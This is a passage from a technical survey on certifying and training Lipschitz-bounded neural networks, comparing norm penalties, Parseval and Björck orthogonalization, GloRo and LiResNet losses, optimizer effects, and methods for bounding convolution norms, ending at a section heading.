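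The weighted averages that replace the sums at skip connections use nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If every branch has a constant of at most 1, so does the average. The network learns these weights, and after each gradient update the method moves them to the nearest valid set. It subtracts the same number from every weight and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the number so that the total is 1. Weights of 0.8 and 0.5 become 0.65 and 0.35, and weights of 1.2 and 0.1 become 1 and 0.

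Cisse and colleagues don't apply the correction to the final layer. They use ordinary weight decay to keep its norm small, so even perfectly orthogonal hidden layers would not fix the whole network's Lipschitz constant in advance.

### How strong is the pull?

The Parseval update is a weak form of an algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971 for finding the orthogonal matrix nearest to a given one. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, showed that setting β to one half gives exactly one round of its simplest version:

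W ← (3/2)·W − (1/2)·WWᵀW

σ → σ(3 − σ²)/2.

Under this rule, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Convergence speeds up near 1, because a small error e becomes about 1.5e² in the next round. Björck orthonormalization fails from some starting values. A singular value of 3 would jump to −9 and then grow in magnitude without limit, and a singular value of zero stays at zero. Anil and colleagues prevent the unlimited growth by first scaling the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1.

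Cisse and colleagues used a β of 0.0003 on CIFAR and 0.0001 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. With a larger β of 0.001, one correction still moves a singular value of 0.5 only to 0.5004. If the classification loss didn't oppose these corrections, it would take about 2,000 of them to match three rounds of Björck's algorithm, or about 6,800 with β = 0.0003. The CIFAR networks trained for about 78,000 steps, which is long enough for such small corrections to add up. Their final effect depends on how strongly the classification loss pushes in the other direction.

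Where the singular values settle also depends on the learning rate, because the correction is separate from the gradient update. On CIFAR, Cisse and colleagues lowered the learning rate in three stages from 0.1 to 0.0008. If β stays constant, this makes the correction 125 times stronger relative to the gradient update. Suppose the classification loss falls by 0.01 for each unit added to a singular value. With β = 0.0003, plain gradient descent and the correction balance at a singular value of about 1.72 at the first learning rate and about 1.01 at the last.

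This may help explain why reports differ on how orthogonal Parseval networks become. Cisse and colleagues plotted histograms of the singular values in two layers of a fully connected network after training on CIFAR-10. With the Parseval correction, the values were tightly concentrated around 1. Plain training spread them widely, with nearly as many small values as large, and weight decay left many close to zero. Cisse and colleagues report similar histograms for convolutional networks. However, Anil and colleagues found in experiments on handwritten digits that the matrices could remain far from orthogonal, and warned that stopping training early makes this more likely.

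Anil and colleagues instead apply Björck's algorithm inside the network, so that the signal passes through the corrected matrix and the gradient includes the effect of the correction. They found that two or three rounds per training step were enough, with 15 or more at the end to enforce the limit tightly. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) uses 20 rounds throughout. The formula is the same as in Parseval training except for the step size, but with enough rounds it serves as a hard constraint.

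A weak orthogonality penalty can also have almost no effect. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) tested such penalties on a learned transformation between the representations of different models. Penalty weights of 0.001 and 0.01 gave about the same results as no orthogonality constraint, because the other terms in the loss favored a transformation that was not orthogonal. The paper instead gives the penalty a weight of 1 and applies it only while ‖WᵀW − I‖ is above a chosen threshold.

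*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) also keeps the pull separate from the gradient, but for a different purpose. It pulls singular values towards one to keep networks able to learn as their tasks change. Its optimizer, AdamO, is a variant of Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient according to the gradient's recent size. Adam would also rescale the gradient of a penalty in the loss, so AdamO applies the pull as a separate step.

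### Parseval networks under attack

To test robustness, Cisse and colleagues trained wide residual networks, which are image networks with skip connections and many channels per layer. The CIFAR networks had 28 layers. They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once, then moves every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The table gives their 2017 results as percentages of test images classified correctly. Attack size is the length of the change divided by the length of the image, converted from the paper's signal-to-noise ratios. Adversarial training means that half of the images in each training batch were attacked this way.

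| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, 1% change | CIFAR-10, 2.2% change | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, 1% change | CIFAR-100, 2.2% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 76.6 | 67.2 | 79.7 | 44.6 | 34.5 |
| Parseval | 96.3 | 81.8 | 69.1 | 80.7 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| Adversarial | 95.5 | 86.8 | 84.9 | 79.2 | 56.7 | 51.8 |
| Parseval and adversarial | 96.1 | 86.9 | 84.5 | 80.2 | 58.9 | 39.6 |

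Parseval training beat ordinary training in every column without lowering accuracy on clean images. On SVHN, however, the gains were much smaller, at about one percentage point or less, and accuracy on clean images fell slightly. For very small changes of about 0.3%, Parseval training alone also beat adversarial training alone on CIFAR-10, at 93.0% against 91.2%. It was far worse than adversarial training for the largest changes, and combining the two methods on CIFAR-100 gave lower accuracy than adversarial training alone.

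The weighted averages also mattered. A network with the orthogonality correction but ordinary sums reached 61.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the largest attack, below the 67.2% from ordinary training.

None of this robustness was certified, and the attack takes only a single gradient step.

Tsuzuku and colleagues tried a stronger attack in 2018. They trained 16-layer wide residual networks on SVHN, following Cisse and colleagues' setup, and attacked them with Carlini and Wagner's method, which here searched for a damaging change over 100 steps. For changes of length 0.5, accuracy was 21.0% with weight decay, 20.4% with the spectral-norm penalty and 17.9% with Parseval training. Neither penalty had a clear advantage over weight decay at any size they tested. Their own Lipschitz-margin training reached 55.1%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about two points.

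They give two reasons for the difference. The penalties don't enlarge the margins, and batch normalization cancels the effect of shrinking the weights. If a penalty halves the weights of a layer, the standard deviation of each feature also halves, and batch normalization divides by that standard deviation, which restores the old output.

### Penalizing the bound on the whole network

Both problems call for a loss that includes the bound on the entire network's sensitivity as well as the class scores. Lipschitz-margin training adds a multiple of the bound to the score of every wrong class. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) include the bound in the score of an extra "abstain" class, and they call the resulting classifiers GloRo Nets.

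Suppose the network ranks class j first, with score fⱼ. Let wⱼ and wᵢ be the final-layer weights for classes j and i, and let K be the product bound on all the layers before the final one. The gap between the two scores depends on the final layer only through wⱼ − wᵢ, so its Lipschitz constant is at most

Kⱼᵢ = ‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖·K.

The score of the abstain class is the largest value of

fᵢ + ε·Kⱼᵢ

over all the rivals i, where ε is the radius to certify. If fⱼ is higher than this, no change to the input smaller than ε can put a rival in front, and the answer has a certificate. Otherwise the classifier abstains. For example, let the top two scores be 3 and 2.4, with Kⱼᵢ = 5 and ε = 0.141. The abstain score is 2.4 + 0.705 = 3.105, so the classifier abstains. If training reduces Kⱼᵢ to 4 without changing the scores, the abstain score falls to 2.964 and the answer is certified.

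Training needs no separate penalty term. Abstaining is never the correct label, so the ordinary classification loss already penalizes any probability on it. Let p be the probability that the network assigns to abstaining. Raising the abstain score slightly raises the loss by p times as much. Since K is a product, its derivative with respect to the norm σ of one layer is K/σ. The loss therefore pushes down on each norm with a slope of

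p·ε·‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖·K/σ.

This acts on the same single direction, uvᵀ, as Yoshida and Miyato's penalty, but its strength changes during training. It is strong on images where the network is likely to abstain and fades as p approaches zero. There is no fixed λ to balance against the classification loss. Leino and colleagues also tried a version with separate terms for correct and robust predictions, which improved the certified results further.

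The method uses one bound for all inputs. A bound on the stretching near a particular image could be smaller, but computing it for every image takes more time and memory. Leino and colleagues proved that for any finite set of points that local bounds can certify, there is some function whose global constant certifies them all. The proof does not guarantee that training will find such a function, or that the product bound will be close to that function's true constant. In practice, the bound for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 was over ten million after ordinary training and 15.8 after GloRo training.

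Leino and colleagues estimate the layer norms by power iteration, as in spectral normalization. A certificate requires a true upper bound, so they run the iteration to convergence after training. Later work found flaws in this certifier.

The product bound can be loose for networks with skip connections. If a block adds its input to the output of a branch with Lipschitz constant K_g, the usual bound on the block's constant is 1 + K_g. This bound is exact only if the branch scales some input by its maximum factor without turning it. If the branch halves its input and turns it by 90°, the block's true constant is √1.25, or about 1.12, while the bound is 1.5. Over twelve such blocks, the product of the true constants is about 3.8, while the product of the bounds is about 130. A loss that includes the bound would therefore penalize the network for much more stretching than it does.

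Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, removed this error by making the branch linear. Each block of their LiResNet computes

x + Conv(x),

and the activation function comes after the addition. The whole block is then a single convolution, whose filters are those of Conv with a 1 added at the center wherever a channel feeds into itself. Power iteration on the combined filters estimates the norm of the block directly, with no need for 1 + K_g. The skip connection still helps gradients through a deep network, and stacking many blocks with activations between them makes up for the missing nonlinearity inside each one.

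Hu, Zou and colleagues also changed the loss. GloRo's abstain score depends only on the most threatening rival class, which changes often when there are many classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it changed from one pass through the data to the next for more than 30% of the images early in training, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Training against the new rival can then undo progress against the old one. Their EMMA (efficient margin maximization) loss therefore raises every wrong score, as Lipschitz-margin training does, but adapts the amount to each class.

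For an image of class y, the current radius against a wrong class i is

κᵢ = (f_y − fᵢ)/K_yᵢ.

The loss adds κᵢ·K_yᵢ to the score of class i, after replacing κᵢ with 0 if it is negative and with ε if it is larger than ε. There are three cases:

- If class i is ahead of the correct class, nothing is added, and the loss is the ordinary one for that class.
- If the correct class leads but the radius is below ε, the addition raises the wrong score until it equals the correct one. The loss then pushes for a larger lead or a smaller bound.
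- Once the radius exceeds ε, the addition stays at ε·K_yᵢ, and the pressure declines as the lead grows further.

The radius must be held constant when gradients are computed. Otherwise fᵢ + κᵢ·K_yᵢ would simplify to f_y in the second case, and the score of the wrong class would drop out of the loss. Holding the radius constant also keeps the bound K_yᵢ in the loss, so the optimizer can reduce it. In the 2023 experiments, this loss helped most with many classes, raising LiResNet's certified robust accuracy from 28.8% to 30.3% on Tiny-ImageNet but only from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10.

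## Is it better to penalize the norm or to enforce the limit?

Penalizing the norm and enforcing a limit can both lead to a valid certificate, because the certified radius depends only on the final weights, not on how training arrived at them. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) compares training methods that limit the Frobenius norm, the individual entries, the operator norm, or both the operator norm and the length of the longest row. It computes every radius from the trained weights, so the radii differ because the methods found different weights, not because their limits are defined differently. Limiting the operator norm led to much larger radii than limiting the Frobenius norm or the entries. Adding the row limit increased the radius by another 20% at 70% accuracy on one synthetic task.

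Only a hard constraint fixes the bound in advance. A certificate on the finished network does not require this, so when a certificate is the goal, the choice depends on which approach trains the better network.

### Does penalizing a sum control a product?

Gouk and colleagues object that Yoshida and Miyato's penalty adds the layers' norms (it actually adds their squares), whereas the product bound multiplies them. Two layers with norms 4 and 1 have a product of 4, and their squares sum to 17. Two layers with norms of 2.5 each have a larger product, 6.25, but their squares sum to only 12.5. The penalty therefore favors the second pair, even though its bound is worse.

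However, a ReLU network can compute the same function with different norms. Because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by c and dividing the second layer's weights by c leaves the output unchanged. With c = ½, the norms 4 and 1 become 2 and 2. Their squares add up to 8, so the penalty is now lower for the pair with the smaller product.

This works for any number of layers. Multiply the weights of layer i by cᵢ, where all the factors multiply to 1, and multiply its biases by c₁c₂⋯cᵢ. The function and the product P of the norms stay the same. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means,

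σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_d² ≥ d·P^(2/d),

with equality only when all d norms are equal. The smallest penalty for a given function and product is therefore (λ/2)·d·P^(2/d), which grows with P.

The penalty also pushes the layer norms to be equal. Moving scale from layer i to layer j leaves the classification loss unchanged but changes the penalty with a slope of λ(σⱼ² − σᵢ²). Wherever the gradient of the total loss is zero, this slope must be zero, so all the norms are equal.

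The objection is therefore wrong about the penalty's direction in a plain ReLU network, but partly right about its strength. With two layers, the smallest penalty is λP, which is proportional to the product P. With ten layers, it is 5λ·P^0.2, so halving the bound P from 1,024 to 512 lowers the penalty by only 13%.

Gouk and colleagues tried penalizing the product of the layer norms directly and found it difficult to train any deep network. They suspect that the optimization problem is badly conditioned because the product can become very large. If P is the product and σ is one layer's norm, the slope of P with respect to σ is P/σ. This is about 262,000 for ten layers with norms of 4 and about 0.002 for ten layers with norms of 0.5, so no single penalty weight suits both. The slope of σ²/2 is σ, which changes only from 4 to 0.5. GloRo training does use the product, but it pushes the product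 down less once the network's answers are certified.

In a residual network, by contrast, each block has the form x + g(x). If each branch g has two weight layers with a ReLU between them, and Kᵢ is the product of the two norms in block i, then the bound on the network's sensitivity is the product of the factors 1 + Kᵢ. Scale can move between the two layers of a branch but not from one branch to another, because the skip connection carries x past the branch unchanged. The smallest penalty for given Kᵢ is therefore λ times their sum.

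Here a smaller sum can come with a larger product. Two blocks with K = 1 and K = 0 have a sum of 1 and a bound of 2. Two blocks that both have K = 0.45 have a smaller sum, 0.9, but a larger bound, about 2.10. A small sum still guarantees a small bound, though, because 1 + K is at most e^K, which makes the bound on the whole network at most e raised to the sum of the Kᵢ.

### When do equal limits cost nothing?

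Rescaling also helps to settle how to divide capacity among layers under hard constraints. Gouk and colleagues gave all layers of the same type the same limit, but they thought this was probably inappropriate and described dividing capacity efficiently as an open problem.

For a plain chain of d ReLU layers, limiting each layer's norm to λ allows every function that limiting the product of the norms to λ^d allows, because the layers can be rescaled without changing the function. For example, a network with layer norms of 8, 1 and 1 can be rescaled to norms of 2, 2 and 2, which satisfies a limit of 2 per layer. This does not show how easily training finds the rescaled weights.

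The argument depends on three conditions:

- **Biases must be free to change.** Rescaling norms of 1, 1 and 8 to 2, 2 and 2 multiplies the first layer's biases by 2 and the second layer's by 4. Capping the operator norm puts no limit on biases, but a separate limit or weight decay on them could make the rescaled network unavailable or more expensive.
- **The network must not have residual branches.** If two blocks have K = 1 and K = 0, the bound is 2. Dividing that bound equally would limit each block to √2, and each K to 0.41, which excludes the first block.
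- **The activation must scale with its input.** ReLU, leaky ReLU and the absolute value do, but tanh does not. The function 0.25·tanh(4x) has weights of 4 and 0.25, whose product is 1. With both weights limited to 1, a single tanh unit cannot compute it. An outer weight of 0.25 is necessary to get the right maximum, and the slope at zero would then be at most 0.25 instead of 1.

*DREG* (2026) proposes penalizing each layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. Spectral normalization constrains every layer alike, whereas this penalty is strongest where the derivatives are largest, which could help in networks where scale cannot move freely. But derivatives measured on training examples do not bound the derivatives at other inputs, so a certificate would still have to come from the norms.

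### Choosing the penalty weight or the limit

For linear models with a convex loss, penalizing the norm is equivalent to limiting it, in that every penalty weight gives the same solution as some limit, and vice versa. Gouk and colleagues give two reasons why this equivalence does not extend to deep networks. It requires a convex loss, which deep networks lack, and it assumes that training reaches a point where the gradient is zero, whereas in practice people stop when accuracy on held-out data stops improving.

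Without convexity, only one direction of the equivalence is guaranteed. Weights that minimize the loss plus the penalty also have the lowest loss among all weights with an equal or smaller penalty, so they solve the constrained problem for that level of the penalty. But a solution to the constrained problem may not minimize the loss plus the penalty for any penalty weight. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 1.0 at a norm of 1, 0.9 at a norm of 2 and 0.2 at a norm of 3, and the penalty is λ times the norm. A norm of 2 beats a norm of 1 only if λ is below 0.1, and beats a norm of 3 only if λ is above 0.7. No λ satisfies both conditions, but a norm of 2 is the best choice under a limit of 2. The methods can also differ when training stops early, because the penalty may still be shrinking the norms, whereas a hard constraint holds whenever training stops.

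A limit is not necessarily easier to tune than a penalty. Gouk and colleagues multiplied all the limits of a tuned network by a common factor and retrained it on CIFAR-100. Limits that were even slightly too small caused a massive loss of accuracy. As the limits grew too large, accuracy declined slowly towards that of a network without limits. The number of layers helps to explain this sensitivity, because reducing the limits of 19 layers by 20% reduces their product by almost 99%. The best limits also varied so much between datasets and networks that there was no typical range to start from.

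The choice is somewhat easier when a certificate is needed, because in a plain ReLU network one can fix the bound at 1 and adjust the margin used in the loss instead.

### Momentum, Adam and the step that follows

Projection can cause trouble with momentum, which adds a running total of past gradients to each step. The projection changes the weights after each update but not this total. Suppose the gradient has long pushed a layer's top singular value upwards with a strength of 1, and momentum retains 90% of the total at each step. The total is then close to 10. If the gradient reverses, the total falls to 8, 6.2, 4.6, 3.1, 1.8 and 0.6 before it turns negative. The optimizer therefore pushes against the limit for six more steps, and if the projection rescales the matrix, each push also shrinks the other singular values. Spectral normalization avoids most of this buildup because its gradient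 already accounts for the division by the norm.

Gouk and colleagues acknowledge that their rescaling is not the Euclidean projection that convergence proofs require. They saw no harm to performance with either Adam or Nesterov momentum, a form of momentum that looks one step ahead. But in the 2018 version of their paper, they report that networks with the projection depended heavily on lowering the learning rate. During the first 120 passes through CIFAR-100, wide residual networks without the projection were on track for much better test accuracy.

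Adam causes a different problem for each approach. With a penalty in the loss, Adam rescales the penalty's gradient entry by entry, so the penalty no longer acts only on the top singular value. With a projection, Adam's updates can be too large. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.001, a step in a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix can have an operator norm of about 1.02 if the signs of the moves line up. That could double a norm of 1, and rescaling the matrix back to 1 would then halve the singular values that the step had not changed.

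Muon keeps the norm of each step at or below the learning rate η. Bounded steps can even turn ordinary weight decay into a hard constraint, as Newhouse and colleagues explain. If a matrix has norm w, one step of weight decay with strength λ followed by a bounded update gives a norm of at most

(1 − λη)·w + η.

If the norm w is at most 1/λ before an update, it is also at most 1/λ afterward. A strength of λ = 0.5 therefore keeps the norm at or below 2 throughout training if it starts there. AdamW, which is Adam with separate weight decay, doesn't guarantee this because its updates can be much larger.

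This limit comes from shrinking all the singular values. Newhouse and colleagues also describe a version of weight decay that acts only above a threshold β, moving each larger singular value a fraction λ of the way back to β. With bounded updates, the norm settles at no more than

β + η·(1 − λ)/λ.

For β = 1 and λ = 0.1, this is 1.09 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 1.009 at 0.001. The method starts as a soft pull and approaches a known limit as the learning rate falls.

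Optimizers can also enforce a limit as part of the update. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) includes a method that takes a bounded step and then clips every singular value into a chosen range. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) describes a method that avoids clipping by choosing a step that leaves the top singular value unchanged. If that value is S and the next one is σ₂, a step of norm at most S − σ₂ cannot push any other singular value above S. With S = 1 and σ₂ = 0.9, the step can have a norm of up to 0.1. The allowed norm falls to zero when several singular values are at the limit, as they tend to be after clipping.

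### Direct comparisons

Gouk and colleagues compared their projection with Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on several image datasets. In their 2018 results, the projection did better on VGG19, a plain chain of layers. For the version published in 2021, they repeated the experiments with batch normalization in every network. The table gives the percentage of unattacked test images classified correctly. SINS-10 contains larger images in ten classes, with only 9,000 training images in each of its ten parts.

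| Network and dataset | Version | Neither | Penalty | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 2018 | 88.39 | 87.30 | 88.98 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 2021 | 90.43 | 90.14 | 92.57 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 2018 | 56.14 | 56.21 | 57.51 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 2021 | 65.46 | 65.32 | 68.25 |
| Wide residual, CIFAR-10 | 2021 | 95.13 | 95.21 | 95.32 |
| Wide residual, CIFAR-100 | 2021 | 77.94 | 77.93 | 79.00 |
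| VGG-style, SINS-10 | 2021 | 63.73 | 63.81 | 69.96 |
| Wide residual, SINS-10 | 2021 | 68.26 | 76.85 | 75.89 |

The projection clearly outperforms the penalty on the VGG networks and slightly outperforms it on wide residual networks trained on CIFAR. On SINS-10, the penalty did slightly better on the wide residual network, though the gap is smaller than the variation between the ten parts. Gouk and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10: the penalty did very well on wide residual networks with little data and lost its advantage as the data grew.

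The penalty and the projection take similar amounts of time, so speed gives little reason to choose one over the other. In Gouk and colleagues' experiments, one pass through CIFAR-10 with VGG19 took 48 seconds with the penalty, 52 with the projection and 40 with neither.

These experiments are weak evidence on whether penalties or constraints work better, because the two methods also limited different norms. The projection capped the norm of the convolution itself, while the penalty applied to the norm of the flattened filter matrix, which can be much smaller.

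Batch normalization made the comparison even less equal, because the projection had a separate limit for the batch normalization layers, whereas Gouk and colleagues tuned penalties only for the convolutional and fully connected layers. Batch normalization cancels the shrinking these penalties cause, so they had little control over the function's scale. The 2018 results fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, the projection added only 0.6 points without batch normalization, but raised accuracy from 90.45% to 93.25% with it. The penalty's large gain on SINS-10 shows that it can also help in another way, perhaps by flattening the spectrum.

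In 2018 the penalty did not converge on a wide residual network trained on SVHN, ending at 9.09% accuracy. In the revised experiments it reached 98.02%, compared with 97.93% for the projection, so the earlier failure was not inherent to the method.

A newer comparison is fairer because it also measures the Lipschitz bound. Newhouse and colleagues trained a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 with Muon and seven ways of controlling the norm, including the spectral-norm penalty. Spectral normalization and two forms of clipping gave the lowest loss for a given bound. Only these three came within one percentage point of the accuracy of ordinary weight decay while reaching a lower bound, and the others came within four points. These results support enforcing the limit, at least for small networks and this optimizer, though the comparison did not include certified accuracy.

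The same paper shows that networks with similar clean accuracy can have very different bounds. A network trained with AdamW and weight decay and one trained with Muon and the soft cap both classified about 45% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Their bounds, converted to Euclidean distance, were about 435 and 0.87 respectively. The second network also held up better under attack, but the optimizers differed too, so this cannot be attributed to the cap alone.

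### Numerical stability

Penalizing the whole product can cause numerical problems in large networks. Hu and colleagues report that LiResNet occasionally overflowed on ImageNet when they trained it in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that speeds up training and saves memory. They had to use 32-bit numbers for LiResNet instead, while their own network of orthogonal layers trained stably in bfloat16.

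Bfloat16 covers almost the same range as 32-bit floating point but keeps only two or three significant digits. The overflow therefore probably began with rounding errors, rather than with a product too large for bfloat16 but small enough for 32 bits. Either the power iteration that estimates the block norms or the multiplication of those norms could have amplified the errors. Yoshida and Miyato's penalty involves no such product, so this instability is not evidence against penalties in general.

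Enforced limits can work at even lower precision. Newhouse and colleagues put a hard limit on the weight norms of transformers with 145 million parameters and trained them using 8-bit matrix multiplications in the linear layers. They removed the usual stabilizing components, such as layer normalization, and the same network diverged when trained without the limit.

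## Do these methods really keep the norm below the limit?

Rescaling caps a layer's norm only if the number it divides by is at least as large as that norm. If a program estimates a norm as 1 when it is 3, the layer can still triple the distance between two inputs, and the certified radius comes out three times too large. Programs have underestimated norms because they measured the wrong matrix, stopped an estimate too early or had bugs.

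### The flattened kernel

For convolutions, Yoshida and Miyato's penalty and early versions of spectral normalization use the norm of the flattened kernel (the filter weights arranged as a matrix) when they should use the norm of the convolution.

A single-channel 3×3 kernel of ones flattens to a row of nine ones, whose norm is √9 = 3. But the convolution has norm 9 under circular padding, which joins opposite edges of the image so that every pixel has eight neighbors. It replaces each pixel with the sum of nine pixels, so it makes a constant image nine times as bright. It cannot increase any image's norm by a larger factor, because its output is the sum of nine shifted copies of the image, each with the same norm as the original.

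After normalization divides the kernel by 3, the layer still stretches a constant image by a factor of 3. Ten such layers stretch it by 3¹⁰ = 59,049. ReLUs between the layers don't reduce this, since a bright constant image has no negative values to remove. But the program would report a bound of 1, so every certified radius would be 59,049 times too large.

Tsuzuku and colleagues' limit on this error follows from the overlap between patches. Let K be the flattened kernel, which acts on one k×k patch of the input x at a time. Then

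‖output‖² = Σ ‖K·patch‖² ≤ ‖K‖²·Σ ‖patch‖² ≤ k²·‖K‖²·‖x‖²,

because each input value appears in at most k² patches. The kernel of ones reaches this limit, a factor of k. A kernel whose only nonzero weight is at its center has no error at all, and neither does a 1×1 convolution.

Trained networks fall in between. *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) lists both norms for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The true norm is between 1.6 and 2.7 times the flattened norm in the sixteen 3×3 layers, and 3.9 times as large in the 7×7 first layer. The sixteen factors multiply to about half a million, so for a plain chain of such layers, a certificate based on the flattened norms would be far too low to trust.

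The mistake of limiting the norm of the flattened kernel instead of the convolution itself may be harmless when accuracy is the only goal, since one tunes the limit anyway. In *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018) clipped the singular values of a residual network on CIFAR-10 both ways. The best accuracy was the same, although the best limit was different.

### Measuring the convolution itself

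The simplest remedy is to multiply the flattened norm by k. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) also proves that this gives an upper bound for ordinary convolutions, which pad the image with zeros, as well as for circular ones. But the bound overestimates the norms of the 3×3 layers in ResNet-18 by 10% to 82%. Singla and Feizi improve on it by flattening the kernel in four ways. Each of the four norms gives an upper bound when multiplied by k, and they take the smallest, which overestimates the norms of the same layers by 2% to 55%.

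Even errors of this size accumulate across layers. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) used the four-way bound for whole networks in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*. The resulting bound was about 24 times as large as their reference value for VGG16 and about 88 times as large for ResNet-18.

Gouk and colleagues run power iteration through the convolution itself, so their estimate accounts for the layer's padding and stride (the number of pixels the filter moves at a time). However, each round takes longer on larger images, and the estimate is still only a lower bound on the layer's norm.

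Sedghi and colleagues instead compute all the singular values, using the Fourier transform. With circular padding, a convolution treats every position alike, so it changes only a wave's height and position, not its frequency. With one channel, the singular values are the factors by which the heights change, which equal the magnitudes of the kernel's two-dimensional Fourier transform. The kernel of ones multiplies a constant image, which has frequency zero, by 9. It multiplies a checkerboard of +1 and −1 by only 1, because the nine values in each patch nearly cancel.

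With several channels, each frequency has a small matrix that mixes the channels. The singular values of all these matrices, taken together, are the singular values of the convolution. For 64 channels and a 32×32 image, computing them from 1,024 matrices of size 64×64 takes roughly a million times fewer operations than using one matrix with 65,536 rows and columns. The code is two lines of NumPy, a standard numerical library.

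Once the singular values are known, they can be clipped, but the clipped convolution generally needs a kernel as large as the image. Sedghi and colleagues cut it back to k×k, which can push the norm above the limit again. For example, the kernel (1, 1, 1) on a circle of four pixels has norm 3. Clipping its singular values at 1 gives the four weights 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Dropping the last weight leaves a norm of 1.5. Repeating both steps gives 1.125, and a third round gives about 1.03. Sedghi and colleagues found that a single round often came close to the limit, so they ran one every 100 training steps. This is enough for regularization, but a certificate must be based on the norm of the final k×k kernel.

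The Fourier method is exact only for circular padding. Delattre and colleagues compared circular and zero padding on the layers of a trained ResNet-18 and found norms within 1% of each other. But in one layer the circular norm was 4.39 and the estimate for zero padding was 4.41, so the circular norm is not always a safe substitute. Zero padding gives the same output as adding enough zeros at the edge of the image, applying the circular convolution and cropping the result. Adding zeros preserves a vector's length and cropping cannot increase it, so the circular norm on the slightly larger image is an upper bound on the norm with zero padding. For a 3×3 kernel, one extra row and column are enough.

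A similar argument shows that a convolution's norm at stride 1 is an upper bound on its norm at any larger stride, because a larger stride only discards some of the outputs. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) notes that there is no known practical way to list all the singular values of a convolution with a stride above 1, and uses power iteration for the largest and smallest.

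More recent work has mostly made these computations faster. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, treat the kernel as a four-dimensional array instead of flattening it. This array's norm times a constant is an upper bound on the convolution's norm for any image size. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) computes all the singular values in time that grows only linearly with the size of the problem. Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026), in *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors*, store a layer's weights as Fourier coefficients, so computing exact norms takes almost no extra work under circular padding. They describe the resulting certificates as diagnostics, not as guarantees of robustness.

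### Power iteration errs on the unsafe side

Power iteration never overestimates a norm, so stopping it too early can only make the certified radius too large.

Delattre and colleagues measured the error in estimates of the norm on 100 random matrices with 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Their own method, Gram iteration, overestimates the norm instead of underestimating it as power iteration does.

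| Method | Rounds | Average error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | 10 | 3.3% too low | 1.1 ms |
| Power iteration | 100 | 0.14% too low | 10 ms |
| Power iteration | 1,000 | 0.0002% too low | 104 ms |
| Gram iteration | 10 | 0.0007% too high | 1.8 ms |
| Gram iteration | 12 | under a billionth of 1% too high | 2.1 ms |

An error of 3.3% in each of 20 layers would make the certified radius almost twice as large as it should be. These runs started from random vectors. Spectral normalization usually does better because it keeps its vector from one training step to the next, but there is still no way to tell from the method how far its estimate is below the true norm.

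A small gap between the top two singular values slows convergence but doesn't by itself cause a large error. If the second value is 99% of the first and the rest are much smaller, the estimate soon comes within 1% of the norm, whatever the mix of the top two directions. The error can stay larger for longer when many singular values lie a little further below the top one. Suppose one singular value is 1, another 999 are 0.95, and the starting vector contains an equal share of each direction. After ten rounds the 999 smaller values still dominate, and the estimate is 5% too low. After fifty rounds it is about 0.2% too low. Penalties and caps tend to push the largest singular values closer together, so this kind of clustering is plausible in the networks that need a certificate.

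Gram iteration works on the whole matrix instead of a single vector. It starts with M₀ = W and repeats

M_{t+1} = M_tᵀM_t,

which squares every singular value. After t products, the bound is the Frobenius norm of M_t with the squaring undone:

‖M_t‖^(1/2ᵗ) = (Σ σᵢ^(2ᵗ⁺¹))^(1/2ᵗ⁺¹).

The sum includes the largest singular value σ₁, and its other terms cannot be negative, so the result is never below σ₁. After t products on a matrix with n singular values, it is also at most n^(1/2ᵗ⁺¹) times σ₁. For n = 1,000, ten products give an error of at most 0.34%. The error is largest when all the singular values are equal, as in an orthogonal matrix, and each further product then roughly halves it. In the example with singular values clustered at 0.95, the error is 0.7% after six products and less than 0.001% after seven.

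A singular value of 2 becomes 2¹⁰²⁴ after ten products, which is too large for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. Delattre and colleagues therefore rescale the matrix in every round and undo the rescaling at the end. For a convolution, they apply the iteration to the small matrix at each frequency and take the largest result. Bounding ResNet-152 this way took 0.26 seconds, compared with 725 seconds for the full Fourier method.

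AOL rescaling needs no estimate at all, so it cannot go wrong in this way.

### Errors in the code

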